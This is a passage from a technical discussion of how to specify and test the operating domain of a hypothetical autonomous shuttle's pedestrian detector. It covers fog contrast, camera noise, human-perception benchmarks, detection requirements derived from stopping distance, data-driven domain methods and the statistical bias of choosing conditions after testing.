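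A requirement derived in this way applies wherever the vehicle has to drive, but the model may meet it in only some of those places. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting cars with lidar, risk criteria determine the performance targets, and a separate analysis has to establish the conditions in which the detector meets them.

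### What the camera can record

Fog hides people in two ways. Its droplets scatter some of the light travelling from the person to the camera, and they also scatter daylight into the camera from the air in between. A dark coat then looks paler and closer to the grey behind it. Contrast is the difference in brightness between the coat and its background, as a share of the background's brightness. In even fog by day, against a background of fog, it falls with distance *d* as

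contrast at *d* = contrast close up × 0.05^(*d* / *V*)

where *V* is the visibility, measured as meteorological optical range. The 0.05 is the 5% in the definition of that range.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 17.5 m | Contrast left at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 90% | 84% |
| 100 m | 59% | 41% |
| 50 m | 35% | 17% |

When visibility is 100 m, a camera may not get a good view of a person 100 m away, because only 5% of the person's contrast remains at that distance. The 5% threshold is partly a convention. According to IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, an entry in a dictionary of marine navigation aids, meteorologists agreed on it for practical observation, although people manage 2% in ideal conditions. An observer with the 2% threshold would see a black object about 31% further away in the same fog. The American Meteorological Society's *Meteorological range* explains that fixing the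 threshold removes this variation between observers and leaves a figure that depends only on the air. Meteorologists thus solved a version of the circularity problem, because "visible" had depended on who was looking. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* notes that in most cases a sensor's figure roughly equals the visibility an observer would judge from contrast, but is not the same thing.

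The shuttle's makers can now justify their limit. Suppose they want to detect a person whose coat differs from the background by 20% close up, and the camera can reliably record differences of 8%. Fog must then remove no more than 60% of the contrast at 30 m, which requires a visibility of at least 98 m, so the limit of 100 m is just enough. It would not be enough for a coat with a contrast of 10%, or at night, when the shuttle's own headlights would light up the fog in front of the lens.

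The 8% depends on the camera's noise, which gets worse as the light fades. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A pixel that collects *N* photons on average will typically be off by about √*N*, so the noise as a share of the signal is 1/√*N*:

- 10,000 photons: √10,000 / 10,000 = 1%
- 100 photons: √100 / 100 = 10%

The shuttle's dusk band runs from 1,000 lux down to 10. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons at the bright end, it collects 100 at the dark end with the same exposure. A difference of 8% is eight times the noise at the bright end but smaller than the noise at the dark end. Averaging over 100 neighbouring pixels reduces the noise tenfold, so a coat may still be visible in light too dim to show a hand or a face. The camera's electronics also add noise, which matters most in dim light.

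A longer exposure would collect more photons but blur the picture, because in a tenth of a second a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm and the shuttle moves a metre.

Engineers can measure all of this with a grey card, a test chart and a light meter. They should set the margin between contrast and noise at the same stage, because a margin chosen to suit the detector would again make the limits depend on the system being tested. The result is an outer limit on the operating conditions. If almost no signal from a pedestrian reaches the sensor, no model can detect them reliably, and the makers have to add lighting, add another sensor or slow the shuttle down.

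### Measuring what people can see

A trace on the sensor may be too faint for anyone to recognise. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed altered photographs to about 2,000 people to find out how far an image can deteriorate before people make mistakes. Their rule is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's decision either.

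They chose the changes by comparing two software libraries with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Of 50 changes in the libraries, 45 could represent a hazard, and 31 of those could vary smoothly in strength. They tested eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise (random speckle), JPEG compression, and two kinds of colour change.

They also needed a common scale of strength. A software setting won't do, because the same increase in brightness can make a dark photograph clearer and a bright one unreadable. Hu and colleagues used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an image-quality score that compares an altered image with its original and estimates how much of the visual information survives. They define visual change as

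visual change = 1 − VIF

It runs from 0 to 1, and they set it to 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the image.

Participants on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. A noise pattern appeared between images to limit further processing in the brain. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each of the eight changes, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images, and the researchers collected as many answers on originals, for a total of 80,000 answers. They sorted the images by how much they had visually changed and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals, or stopped giving the same answers.

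| Change to the image | Limit for accuracy | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| RGB (colour) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With frost, for example, people recognised cars as well as before up to a visual change of 0.84, and up to 0.91 their answers stayed as stable as on barely altered images. The limits differ so much that no single level of image quality would suit all eight changes. They also depend on a significance test, so a smaller experiment could miss a real decline in human performance and set the limit too high. Models would then be required to recognise images that people cannot.

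Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no significant difference in the curves. The limits did change with the type of photograph. When they ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of low-resolution images, the accuracy limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. They say limits set for one image distribution should not be used for another, so the shuttle's makers could not simply copy the table.

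### Two requirements, and how a bad model can pass them

Hu and colleagues turn the limits into two requirements:

- **Correctness preservation:** on images altered up to the accuracy limit, the model must be right at least as often as on the originals. Testers need to know the correct answers.
- **Prediction preservation:** on images altered up to the limit for unchanged answers, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does on barely altered images. Testers do not need the correct answers.

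They illustrate the check with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and Gaussian noise. They drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, altered them and compared the results. The model's accuracy was on average 0.0045 lower on the noisy images, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The share of answers it kept was 0.0011 below the requirement, with a standard deviation of 0.0045. To be 95% confident that there is no shortfall, the researchers add 1.645 standard deviations and require a result of zero or less:

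- correctness: 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145
- prediction: 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085

ResNet50 fails both requirements. But each shortfall is smaller than its own standard deviation, so the test neither rules out a decline nor establishes one. The test is also extremely strict, because with that much spread ResNet50 would have had to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass, and it was already right on 99.53% of the clean ones. This strictness may be part of the reason none of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

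One of the seven models ranked second for accuracy on compressed images, both on a standard benchmark and under correctness preservation, but last for keeping its answers. It kept 93.65% of them, against a requirement of 99.9%. Its accuracy alone would not have shown this instability.

*DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from deciding whether a photograph contains a car to the harder task of object detection, which it splits into finding an object and then naming it. A detector that meets the requirement for each part also meets it for the whole task. The paper compares two detectors of people that had the same overall score, an average precision of 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each met the requirements, the first scored 0.77 for finding people and 0.84 for naming what it had found, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. If the shuttle brakes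 for any object in its path, its makers might prefer the second detector because it is better at finding people. *DecompoVision* covers 13 object detectors, but according to the project's page *Human Experiment*, the detection and segmentation experiments with human participants used only artificial frost and changes in brightness.

Both of the original requirements compare a model with itself, and neither sets a minimum accuracy. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 classifies three photographs and six brightness-altered versions of them. It is right about one of the three originals and two of the six altered images, so its accuracy is 33% on both sets and it satisfies correctness preservation. It fails prediction preservation only because its answer changes for one of the six altered images. A model that was wrong more consistently would pass that requirement too. The detector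 that always reports an empty road passes both, because its answer never changes and its accuracy is the same in fog as in sunshine.

### A minimum taken from the task

The requirements therefore also need an absolute minimum, and the stopping distance can be used to set one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how to do this for a system that detects signs. It starts from the failure probability that a safety analysis of the whole system allots to detection. The system confirms a sign only after the model detects it in enough of a series of images, so engineers can work back from that failure probability to the detection probability the model needs in each image.

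For the illustrative shuttle, suppose that the safety analysis requires it to confirm 99.9% of pedestrians before they are 17.5 m away. Between 30 m and that point it examines five images, a quarter of a second apart, and it confirms a pedestrian after at least three hits. If *p* is the probability of a hit in each image and the images are independent, the requirement is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≥ 0.999

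The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five hits. The smallest *p* that satisfies this is about 95.25%, so the model may miss a pedestrian in at most 4.75% of images. A detector that scores a hit in one image out of three would confirm only 21% of pedestrians, and the detector that always reports an empty road would confirm none.

The weak point is the assumption that misses in successive images are independent. *Adopting the YOLOv4 Architecture for Low-Latency Multispectral Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* makes the same assumption when it calculates how far away a system detects a person with 99% probability, and from that a safe speed. If the detector finds a person in 90% of images and one hit is enough, two independent images give a detection probability of 1 − 0.1² = 99%. But successive images of the same person are very alike, so if a dark coat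 against a dark hedge causes a miss in one image, it will probably cause another a quarter of a second later. In the worst case, all five images give the same result, and the shuttle fails to confirm 4.75% of pedestrians instead of 0.1%. Its makers should therefore either measure misses over whole encounters or set a much stricter minimum detection rate for single images.

A detector that reports pedestrians everywhere would meet a limit on misses alone. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* points out that false detections can make a vehicle brake or steer unnecessarily, and that engineers can derive a limit on them from the same risk criteria. The shuttle also needs this limit, since passengers may be standing when it brakes.

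### Whether people are the right standard

Once the minimum is set, the human limit is used only to identify conditions that the makers have no good reason to leave out. If most people can recognise a pedestrian in a picture from the shuttle's camera, the makers can hardly claim that the picture contained too little information. Human vision is a relevant standard because streets, signs and reflective jackets are designed for human eyes, and people do the driving that these systems are meant to take over. Anyone can also repeat the experiment without access to the model.

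Human accuracy was still a demanding standard for neural networks in 2024. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of image change. They again showed each image for 200 milliseconds, but gave participants 16 categories to choose from. None of the 21 neural networks matched human accuracy over the whole range of visual change, and the gap was widest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people only at a visual change above 0.85.

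A year later, the comparison came out differently in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which tested 58 vision models and 19 people on images disrupted by mosaics, stickers and other deliberately odd patterns. The people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, and the best models matched or beat the best person. These distortions look nothing like weather, so the result does not show that models see better in fog. But it does mean that human accuracy may no longer be hard for models to reach, and engineers should not treat it as a ceiling.

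Two observers can also be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Error consistency measures how much they fail on the same images, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared errors under many kinds and strengths of distortion and found that people share more mistakes with each other than with almost any model. Vision transformers, a common type of network, were often highly accurate but made the least human-like errors when the distortion was moderate.

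Suppose that a human driver and the shuttle's detector would each miss 5 of the same 100 pedestrians, but not the same 5. The driver would have noticed all five people the detector misses, so they have good reason to think they are visible and may step into the road. The makers should therefore look at individual images as well as averages, and investigate every pedestrian whom nearly all the human viewers saw and the model missed.

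Limits based on human vision can also miss distinctions that affect a model's performance. Shen and colleagues found that four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, but heavy noise of one kind affected the networks more than heavy noise of another. A specification based on what people notice would put both kinds in the same band and average their results.

The 200-millisecond exposure is another compromise. It makes the comparison fairer to a network that processes each image once, but a driver can watch a dim shape for several seconds and see it move. The experiment may therefore understate what people can see, which would make the limits too lenient. It may also overstate what drivers notice, because its participants knew what they were looking for. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review of studies on real roads, describes an experiment in which drivers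 did not know there were objects at the roadside. They noticed the objects later at night than by day, and the distances varied greatly between drivers. *Lighting a Path for Autonomous Vehicle Communication* reports that, outside car parks, catastrophic pedestrian crashes are three to four times more likely in the dark. Tiredness and alcohol may account for some of that, but ordinary human vision at night is still a poor target for a new system.

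In practice, nobody can measure visual change on the road, because VIF needs the original image and a foggy street has no clear version taken at the same moment. Artificial frost also only imitates weather. Testers can use a limit of 0.84 to choose altered images, but an operator cannot use it to decide whether to send the shuttle out.

The shuttle's makers could get usable limits, in metres of visibility and in lux, by repeating the experiment with their own camera. They would photograph a street with and without a mannequin at 30 m, in measured fog and light, and ask people which pictures contain a person. If people succeeded down to a visibility of 80 m, the makers would have to explain why their own limit is 100 m, perhaps by citing the contrast calculation or admitting that they chose a cautious figure. If people failed at 30 m on the darkest part of the route, the shuttle would still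 need 17.5 m to stop, so the makers would have to put up street lamps, fit a sensor that works in the dark or lower the speed there.

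## Finding the limits from data and from the model's own errors

The makers of the hypothetical shuttle can work out what its detector has to handle from stopping distances, contrast and human vision. They still don't know where it will fail, and it may fail in conditions nobody thought to include in the table. Several researchers have therefore looked for limits in recorded data or in the model's own errors. Their methods can uncover weaknesses that experts overlook, but careless use of them brings back the circular assumption that the model is correct.

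### The case against a domain written in human terms

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that engineers who rely too heavily on a human description of the operating domain will gain false confidence and miss safety problems. They accept that such descriptions work for physical machinery, where engineers build a component for a certain temperature range, a simple sensor detects when the temperature leaves it, and the human operator understands the surroundings much as the designers did. A neural network works on arrays of numbers without that understanding, and the boundary between arrays it handles well and badly need not match the boundary between rain and dry weather.

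They give two examples. YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, identified street art on a building as a bus. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, after its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost the information about her path. A table of weather and light levels would not single out a mural or a person pushing a bicycle. Ryan and McDermid think that tightening the description and collecting more data will at best cover a few more cases, perhaps at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.

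They still want engineers to use the human description to design the model. The engineers would then examine the trained model to find its actual operating domain, and report any gaps between that domain and the description to safety engineers. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous enough and no other part of the system could handle it better.

There is good evidence that detectors have weaknesses people would not expect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a 2025 analysis of pedestrian detectors, found that every detector it tested missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent elbows, although straight arms were three times as common in the data. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than those facing towards or away from the camera.

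Weather also affects the detection of some objects more than others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained on clear daytime images. Their scores for locating pedestrians typically fell by less than 15% in fog and snow, but by more in rain and at night. Scores for buses hardly changed in fog, but fell by more than 50% in rain and snow and by more than 75% at night, so a single weather limit is unlikely to suit both pedestrians and buses. People may be unable to see some causes of failure. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a sign detector whose developers first tried combining camera and lidar data in three dimensions. A misalignment of less than a degree, or a delay of milliseconds between the sensors, was enough to separate the lidar's detections from the signs in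 the camera image.

But a model's errors can also be misleading. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports that detectors scored lower on the clear images in one dataset than on some of the bad-weather images. The clear images contained smaller objects and more of the difficult types. A team that took its limits directly from those scores might have excluded clear weather from the normal operating conditions.

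Some weaknesses cannot be turned into limits on operating conditions. The shuttle's makers can keep it in the depot during fog, but they cannot ensure that everyone it encounters has bent elbows. Ryan and McDermid add that someone has to translate the model's internal representation into terms that safety engineers can use, and that every round of training may change the result. They are unsure how feasible the approach is.

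### Two regions with different purposes

A model's actual domain and its ODD serve different purposes, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images may lie inside the ODD but outside the region the model covers. That region can also have gaps, such as a sign the model failed to learn because of the training settings its developers chose. Misreading the rare sign or the unlearned one is a failure inside the ODD.

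The required domain is the set of conditions in which the vehicle has to work. The region of measured competence is the set in which tests have shown that the model meets its requirement. Ryan and McDermid are right that engineers cannot learn the model's competence from a description of the required domain. But finding a gap in that competence does not shrink the required domain. If passengers have to travel home at dusk, the domain still includes dusk even if the detector fails then.

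Records of where and when a vehicle operates can help define the required domain. Records of the model's errors can only help identify the conditions in which the model is competent.

### Building a domain from recorded conditions

Experts can often give a range for each variable but struggle to describe how the variables depend on one another, especially when weather is involved. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), derives these relations from records. Each record is a point with one coordinate for each condition variable. The method has six steps.

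1. People label the records as inside or outside the domain.
2. The team sets aside some of the inside records for step 6. Among the rest, it merges records that differ by less than the instruments can resolve, so that a condition the vehicle met a hundred times counts once.
3. The software places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, around each remaining inside record. The kernel's value is the affinity, which is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance.
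4. The software combines the affinities from all the kernels into one number for any new point.
5. If a record labelled outside has too high a combined affinity, the software shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every outside record is below a set limit.
6. The records set aside in step 2 determine the threshold, which is the lowest combined affinity that still counts as inside.

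For a single variable, the affinity at distance *d* from a record is

affinity = exp(−*d*² / (2*σ*²))

where *σ* is the kernel's width. The software sets the widths from the typical gap between neighbouring records. With 1,000 records, the widest kernels are about 2.6 typical gaps wide, which is enough to join neighbouring records into one region. Isolated records get narrower kernels, so that one unusual drive does not bring a large area into the domain.

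The combined affinity is 1 minus the product of (1 minus each affinity). Suppose the shuttle has two inside records of visibility, each with a kernel 100 m wide, and meets a new visibility 118 m from one and 135 m from the other. The separate affinities are about 0.5 and 0.4, so the combined affinity is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

The new visibility is inside the domain if the threshold is 0.6 and outside if it is 0.8. Several nearby records can thus bring a point into the domain when none could alone, but the total can never exceed 1.

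To set the threshold, the makers decide what share of genuine inside conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they choose 10% and have set aside 999 records, the threshold is the 100th-lowest affinity among those records. A future inside record then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it, if future records come from the same mix of conditions. This guarantee does not limit how many outside conditions the method wrongly lets in.

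Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries. They compared it with the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the records. They scored the method and the hull by their overlap with the true domain, where 1 is a perfect match.

| True domain | Overlap, kernel method | Overlap, convex hull |
|---|---|---|
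| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana shape | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull does badly on the discs because it also covers the empty space between them. On the ring it scores slightly higher than the kernel method, but its mistakes lie further from the true boundary, inside the hole. The kernel method struggles with more variables. With five variables and a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86% of the points outside the true boundary. Setting the threshold from reserved records largely solved this, and the method then rejected at least 93% of outside points in every shape tested, including the one with five variables.

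The real application was an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which works with quantities such as vertical separation and the time until two aircraft are closest. The researchers used 622,110 records for the part that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for the part that gives horizontal advice, then checked the results against the known domains. More than 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside those domains. At the calibrated threshold, however, it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal domain, because the records did not cover large areas of the known domains.

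In a separate test, the team removed a region in which aircraft are within 300 ft of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull accepted 55% of the points in that region. The kernels accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the team supplied points from the region as outside examples.

The calculation is automatic, but people supply the labels, and whether the result is circular depends on why they chose them. The detector has no influence on the domain if the shuttle's makers label a record as inside it because the timetable required a trip in those conditions. But if they choose that label because the detector found everyone, the calculation produces a smooth approximation of the conditions in which the detector happened to work. Christensen and colleagues leave neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs out of their comparison for a related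 reason, which is that such a network would need its own training and safety assurance, and therefore another ODD.

Even with independent labels, the result depends on which conditions were recorded. Christensen and colleagues state that their domain shows where data are dense, not necessarily where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions if they appear among the inside records, and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded. Had the shuttle's makers collected data only from April to September, the method would probably exclude November fog, although passengers travel in November too. The researchers present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge, which seems the right use for it. For example, it could reveal that heavy rain on the shuttle's route almost always comes with poor visibility. The makers could then check this relation against weather records and add it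 to the specification.

### Learning rules from the detector's errors

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) started from the detector's mistakes. They used images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes labelled by weather, type of road and time of day. After removing images with undefined labels, they had 6,127 for learning and 2,626 for validation. They ran a ready-made detector, YOLOv5x6, on every image and recorded whether it missed an object.

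They described each image by its three labels, by its brightness, contrast and clearness, and by whether it was blurry or low in contrast. An algorithm then took the images one at a time and put each into a group with similar conditions, starting a new group if none was close enough. Every group has a prototype, representing its typical conditions, and a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this prototype, expect the detector to be reliable" (or unreliable). The rules are "fuzzy", meaning an image can resemble a prototype to varying degrees.

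The algorithm found ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection:

- clear weather on a city street at night, with a brightness of about 18
- overcast weather on a city street by day, with a brightness of about 111

It classed a snowy city street by day as reliable, though most people would expect snow to cause more trouble than an overcast afternoon. The rules alone don't show whether this is the kind of surprise that Ryan and McDermid predict or an accident of the dataset, as with the clear images that contained smaller objects.

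Salvi and colleagues turned the reliable groups into an ODD in the ISO 34503 format, with the other two groups as exclusions. The ODD covers clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather, and includes 87% of the validation images. It is readable, as they intended, but hard to apply because each exclusion gives only a single value each for brightness, contrast and clearness. If the brightness value is 18.167, for example, a reader can't tell whether 20 is also excluded. They acknowledge that using one prototype to represent a whole group makes the specification uncertain.

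"Suitable" conditions are also suitable only by comparison. Within the eight reliable groups, the calculated error rate was still about 23%. The researchers used this rate in a safety argument about stopped cars, assuming that one appears every 500 m and that every miss causes a crash. The result is about 5 crashes per 10,000 images, or roughly one every three minutes at ten images a second. The assumption about misses is deliberately pessimistic, since a crash would really take 14 in a row, but the result doesn't support calling the detector reliable in these conditions.

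The team also tried the rules as a warning system on the validation images inside the new domain, and compared them with random guesses.

| | Errors flagged, % of images | Errors not flagged, % of images | False alarms, % of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 |
| Random guesses | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |

The rules rarely interrupt the vehicle, so they barely reduce availability, but they also catch only about 4% of the errors. They caught none of the misses that would lead to hitting a stopped car. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their method improves safety while preserving availability, but their results support only the claim about availability. They attribute the small safety gain to the domain, which they say leaves few errors to catch. This explanation is hard to reconcile with errors in about 41% of the images inside the domain.

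Their procedure is not circular, because they tested the rules on images that were not used to learn them. The rules could have failed this test, and in important respects they did. But even perfect rules would have described the conditions in which one version of one detector is competent, and could not have established that a vehicle has no need to drive on city streets at night.

### Looking for weaknesses in terms people have chosen

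Images that reveal a condition with a high error rate must have something in common besides the model getting them wrong. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that the simplest approach, collecting every image the model got wrong, reveals nothing new. In many earlier methods, an algorithm groups the images by how similarly a neural network represents them, and people then have to guess what each group has in common.

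Gannamaneni and colleagues first choose the dimensions, using the ODD and the judgement of safety experts. For pedestrians, these might include clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. A second model, CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, labels every pedestrian along each dimension. An algorithm then searches combinations of labels for groups that are large enough to matter and have unusually many errors. This answers much of Ryan and McDermid's objection, because the errors determine which groups are identified as weak, while people can understand and check how each group is defined. The search cannot find a weakness along a dimension that nobody listed.

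Automatic labels introduce mistakes, which blur the differences between groups. Imagine that the shuttle's detector misses 20% of partly hidden people and 5% of fully visible ones. Of the people whom the labelling model calls hidden, 70% really are, and of those it calls visible, 90% really are. The measured miss rates are then

- labelled hidden: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%
- labelled visible: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

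A real difference of 15 percentage points has shrunk to 9. If the testers check a sample of labels by hand and so learn the 70% and the 90%, they can recover the true figure for hidden people:

(0.9 × 15.5% − 0.3 × 6.5%) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 20%

The correction assumes that the labelling model's mistakes are independent of the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold, which is unsurprising, since a dark, blurred figure is hard for both models. The shuttle's makers have instrument readings for light, rain and visibility, so they would need CLIP or human labellers only for details like clothing.

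In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for deciding what to do once the search has found a weakness. They tried it on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and walking direction, and found failures involving children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They count a failure against the system only if the scenario is physically plausible and within scope. The makers can then repair the system, make the requirement more precise, or revise the stated domain, after which they must evaluate the result again.

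Revising the domain is often the easiest of these repairs, and so the most tempting. Excluding extreme fog may be reasonable if the service can stop running in it. Developers can't exclude children, so they have to improve the detector or add another safeguard. They also have to set the limits on scope, including what counts as "extreme" fog, before the search begins.

### How chance can produce a perfect score

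A team that uses the same test results to set the limits and to show that they work can mislead itself, because some conditions will look good by luck.

Imagine that the shuttle's detector has a true miss rate of 2% in all 24 combinations, so that none is easier than any other. Testers stage 50 encounters with a pedestrian in each. The chance of seeing no misses in a given combination is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

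Since 24 × 0.36 ≈ 8.7, about nine combinations will have no misses. If the makers define those nine as normal, they can truthfully report 450 encounters in normal conditions without a miss. In another 450 encounters in the same nine combinations, they should expect nine misses, and the chance of again having none is about 1 in 9,000.

The other 15 combinations will look worse than they are. Testers should see about 24 misses in the original 1,200 encounters, all in those 15 combinations, for a miss rate of 24 / 750 = 3.2%. The makers might find a plausible explanation for the difference, since several of the rejected combinations will involve rain or darkness.

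In practice, some combinations really are easier, so the selection reflects both real differences and luck. Suppose the true miss rate is 1% in 12 combinations and 5% in the other 12. On average, about 7.3 of the easy ones and 0.9 of the hard ones will show no misses. The true miss rate across the chosen combinations is about 1.5%, compared with 3% across all 24. Halving the rate is useful, but the makers would still report it as 0%.

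Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, study it in clinical trials, where researchers search for a group of patients whom a treatment helps or harms most. Such a search can involve many more candidates than the researchers realise. Two measurements per patient, each split at four points, give up to 136 groups. If the shuttle's makers can include or exclude each of the 24 combinations, they have 2^24, or about 16.8 million, ways to define normal.

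León and Anderson explain that the bias comes from picking the most extreme result out of many, so estimating each result more carefully does not remove it. They correct for it by simulating the whole selection many times with slightly altered data, measuring how much the selected result typically gains from luck, and subtracting that amount. They also require groups whose membership anyone can determine from the patients' measurements without running a fitted model, and a definition of normal operating conditions has to meet the same requirement.

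Testing the chosen group on new data is usually simpler. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) compares the two approaches in simulations, using an independent sample of 500 people for the new test. Methods that reused the same data did badly unless they directly limited extreme estimates. Bayesian methods, which do this, generally did well if their statistical models were well specified. A correction is the best option for trial researchers if they have no more patients to recruit, but the shuttle's makers can stage more encounters. Outsiders can also check a new test much more easily than a statistical correction.

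*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes an "uncertainty wrapper", which estimates how likely a model is to be wrong in the current conditions. One part checks whether the vehicle is within its intended scope, for example by its GPS position. Another uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to sort conditions within that scope, such as rain or a dirty lens. Engineers then measure the error rate at the end of each branch on data they did not use to build the tree. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), each branch needed at least 200 of these new samples, and the researchers calculated the limits on error at 99.9% confidence. In this design, rain can raise the estimated error, but it still counts as within scope however high that estimate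 is.

### Reporting both regions

The shuttle's makers can use their detector's errors without arguing in a circle if they work in this order.

1. Write down the required domain, based on the route and timetable, and leave it unchanged when the results arrive.
2. Test the detector throughout that domain, and use the errors to find where it meets its requirement.
3. If they decide to operate in only part of the domain, define that part by measurable limits and freeze the definition.
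4. Collect new test data, and report the results for the frozen part beside those for the whole required domain.
5. State how much operating time the narrower domain gives up, and what will happen during that time.

The requirement calculated earlier from the stopping distance was that the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than 4.75% of images. The following illustrative report assumes that pedestrians are equally common in all conditions.

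| | Combinations | Hours of service per year | Miss rate on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required domain | 24 | 4,000 | 4.7% |
| Region of measured competence | 17 | 3,600 | 3% |
| Remainder | 7 | 400 | 20% |

The average miss rate over the required domain, 4.7%, is just within the limit, but only because the shuttle spends most of its time in easier conditions. In the remaining seven combinations, the detector misses people in one image out of five. Both figures are needed because the 3% doesn't show the service lost by excluding these combinations, and the 4.7% doesn't show how dangerous they are.

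Operating time is a better measure of the loss than the number of combinations. The seven excluded combinations make up 29% of the 24 in the table but only 10% of the operating hours. Even so, total hours can understate the effect on some people. If most of the 400 excluded hours fall on winter evenings, someone who finishes work at six may have no shuttle home for much of December. The makers could instead run the shuttle at 5 m/s during those hours, or put a driver on board, but they would need to show that either option is safe.

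Some combinations of conditions will belong to neither region because they have had too few tests. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep such cases visible by leaving the domain fixed and reporting each condition separately. Their detector found 65% of the people in all test images and 65% on clear days, but 58% of 375 people on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog result suggests a serious weakness, but 22 people are too few to measure it. *CUBICS* recommends either restricting use in those conditions or testing there first. It also shows that bad records can easily hide such a gap. When some clear-day results were deliberately filed under fog, even a small number visibly raised the fog score, because there were so few real fog results.

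If the frozen domain fails its new test, the makers may narrow it again, but they then need another set of new data. Testing later versions on the same images would gradually make those images part of the data used to choose the domain. Some teams may therefore prefer to set cautious limits at the start to avoid using up several expensive test sets.

After retraining the detector, the makers have to measure its region of measured competence again, because the new version may do better in the rain and worse at dusk. The required domain stays the same because the route and the passengers have not changed, so the makers can use it as a fixed basis for comparing the two versions.

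## Obtaining a record of what was really there

The makers of the hypothetical shuttle can now sort every test scene into one of the 24 combinations without involving the detector. To calculate a miss rate, they also need to know who was in the street. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) distinguishes ground truth, which describes the world perfectly, from a reference, which approximates it with a perception system better than the one under test. Testers only have a reference. If the reference leaves out the same people as the detector, those misses won't be counted, however carefully the testers measured light and rain.

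### How shared mistakes hide a model's failures

Suppose 1,000 pedestrians pass the shuttle during a test and the model misses 30 of them, so its true miss rate is 3%. The reference omits 20 of the 1,000, so the testers can score the model on only 980. The measured miss rate depends on how many of those 20 the model also missed.

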